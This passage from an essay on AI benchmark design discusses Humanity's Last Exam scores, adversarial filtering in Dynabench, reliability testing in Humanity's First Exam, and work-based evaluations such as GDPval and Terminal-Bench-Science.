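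The filter does not explain the rise in scores, because o1's 8.0% already included questions answered correctly by luck on a second try. Contamination could explain part of it, because the public questions and answers have been online since early 2025. A model with web access might even find them during the test. Phan and colleagues removed questions that a simple search could answer, but this does not help if the answer key itself is online. Even so, gains this large, by models from several companies, are good evidence of real progress on difficult academic questions.

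Scores on these tests are poor evidence of how fast models improved at expert work in general. Contributors chose questions that the models of 2024 answered incorrectly, so those models scored far lower than they would have on an ordinary exam, which left later models more room to improve. Choosing photographs that ResNet-50 had misclassified had a similar effect in image recognition.

The score also has less room to rise than it seems. If 15.4% of the official answers were wrong, a model that always answered correctly would score about 85%, only 11 points above Claude Fable 5.2. Phan and colleagues expected models to reach such a limit and planned HLE-Rolling, a version with regular corrections and new questions. They add that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but not, by itself, the ability to do independent research.

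### Can failures measure ability?

SuperGLUE had also rejected whole tasks that were easy for a model, whereas HLE applied the rule to each question, a method called adversarial filtering. Its best-known advocates built Dynabench, a platform that Facebook researchers launched in 2020. A contributor writes an example, immediately sees the model's answer and keeps trying until the model is wrong. Other people then check that the contributor's answer is right. Developers can train a better model on these examples, and contributors then try to fool that one.

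Bowman and Dahl objected that this approach "ultimately only obscures the abilities that we want our benchmarks to measure". A model scores zero on a test made entirely of its own mistakes, however good it is otherwise. The test also loses coverage of whatever the filtering model does well. If that model handles negation, for instance, few questions about negation will survive, and a new model that misreads "not" may lose almost no points.

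They also worried that filtering encourages developers to build models that make different mistakes rather than fewer, for example by training only on text that was not in the filtering model's training data.

Dynabench's documentation gave four reasons for abandoning ordinary tests: models soon reach the top scores, the data contain accidental clues to the answers, researchers tune their models to the test, and the results can be misleading. Kiela and colleagues, who built Dynabench, accepted in their 2021 paper that contributors who try to fool a model may write unnatural examples. They suggested using several different models in the filter, testing new models on every earlier round and adding ordinary data. These measures answer much of the objection if people who report the results include the ordinary data.

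Bowman and Dahl agreed with the other side's complaints about ordinary tests, but wanted to address them with larger and better-labelled datasets. They also saw a use for occasional competitions in which people try to fool several systems and compare how hard each is to fool.

HLE provides some evidence on the incentive problem. DeepSeek R1 was not in the filter, so its different mistakes should have given it an advantage. It scored 8.5% on the text questions, compared with 8.0% for o1 on the full exam, each with a margin of error of about one point. Claude 4 Sonnet, released after the exam, scored 7.8%. Making different mistakes evidently did not help much when several models had to answer a question incorrectly for it to be included, though R1 might have scored even lower if it had been in the filter.

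The loss of coverage is harder to dismiss, because a test that leaves out everything 2024 models could do cannot show whether later models still do those things reliably.

### Easy questions, repeated

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests for these failures with 544 questions that people can answer easily, written by a team from Google DeepMind and Google Cloud. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four similar versions, so that a model cannot do well by getting only one of them right.

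The best five of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When a model had to be right every time across repeated attempts and similar questions, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. A model with a 97% chance of being right each time would get four independent answers all right only 89% of the time, which explains much of the drop. The lower figure still matters to a user who needs the same simple job done every day. Questions about images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

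These questions are easy, but they are not a sample of what people ask, because Kelly and colleagues favoured questions that they would be surprised to see a leading model fail. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that Google also announced a three-week public contest with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail. If the winning tasks enter a later version of the exam, they will introduce the same filter bias that HLE's questions have.

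### Asking for ordinary work

Organizers who wanted typical tasks would ask contributors what they need done, whether or not models can already do it. Terminal-Bench-Science comes close to this. Scientists from institutions around the world contribute tasks from their own research, and other experts review them. The first release has 70 tasks, in fields from the life sciences to the earth sciences, which an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. The benchmark turns research procedures into new tests, whereas BenCSSmark reuses labels from finished projects.

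GDPval's tasks are also based on people's own work, although OpenAI selected the occupations and did not run an open call. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reports that, in July tests, Claude Opus 5 was rated 1861 on the GDPval tasks, more than 100 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A lead of that size means winning at least 64% of comparisons. The three models were almost level on Artificial Analysis' overall index, at 61, 60 and 59.

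Claude Opus 5 also set a record on AA-Briefcase, a test based on four business projects that industry experts built, each lasting several simulated weeks. The models have to find what they need among thousands of files, including spreadsheets, interview transcripts and exported chat messages. But Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5 as the leader on HLE's text questions. A company choosing a model to write reports would have learned more from the work-based tests, even though models rather than clients judged much of the work.

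Harder tests need fewer questions to tell good models apart. Suppose a new model makes a third fewer errors than an old one. If the error rate falls from 60% to 40%, a test with about 100 questions for each model has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it falls from 3% to 2%, the test needs about 3,800 questions for the same chance. Bowman and Dahl make the same point about models that are already accurate, and conclude that tests must become much harder, much larger or both.

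Typical questions can be biased too. Bowman and Dahl point out that questions taken from a product's users reflect what those users think the product can do. People who have learned that a chatbot cannot read their charts stop asking it to, so its records contain few charts. Asking people about their work avoids this, but they may offer their most interesting problem rather than a routine one.

An open call could reduce that bias by asking each contributor to list the last 20 questions they needed answered at work and drawing one at random. The organisers could run current models on every question and publish the results without using them to decide which questions to keep. Anyone who wanted a harder test could then select the questions that models failed, and readers could see how much that choice lowered the scores.
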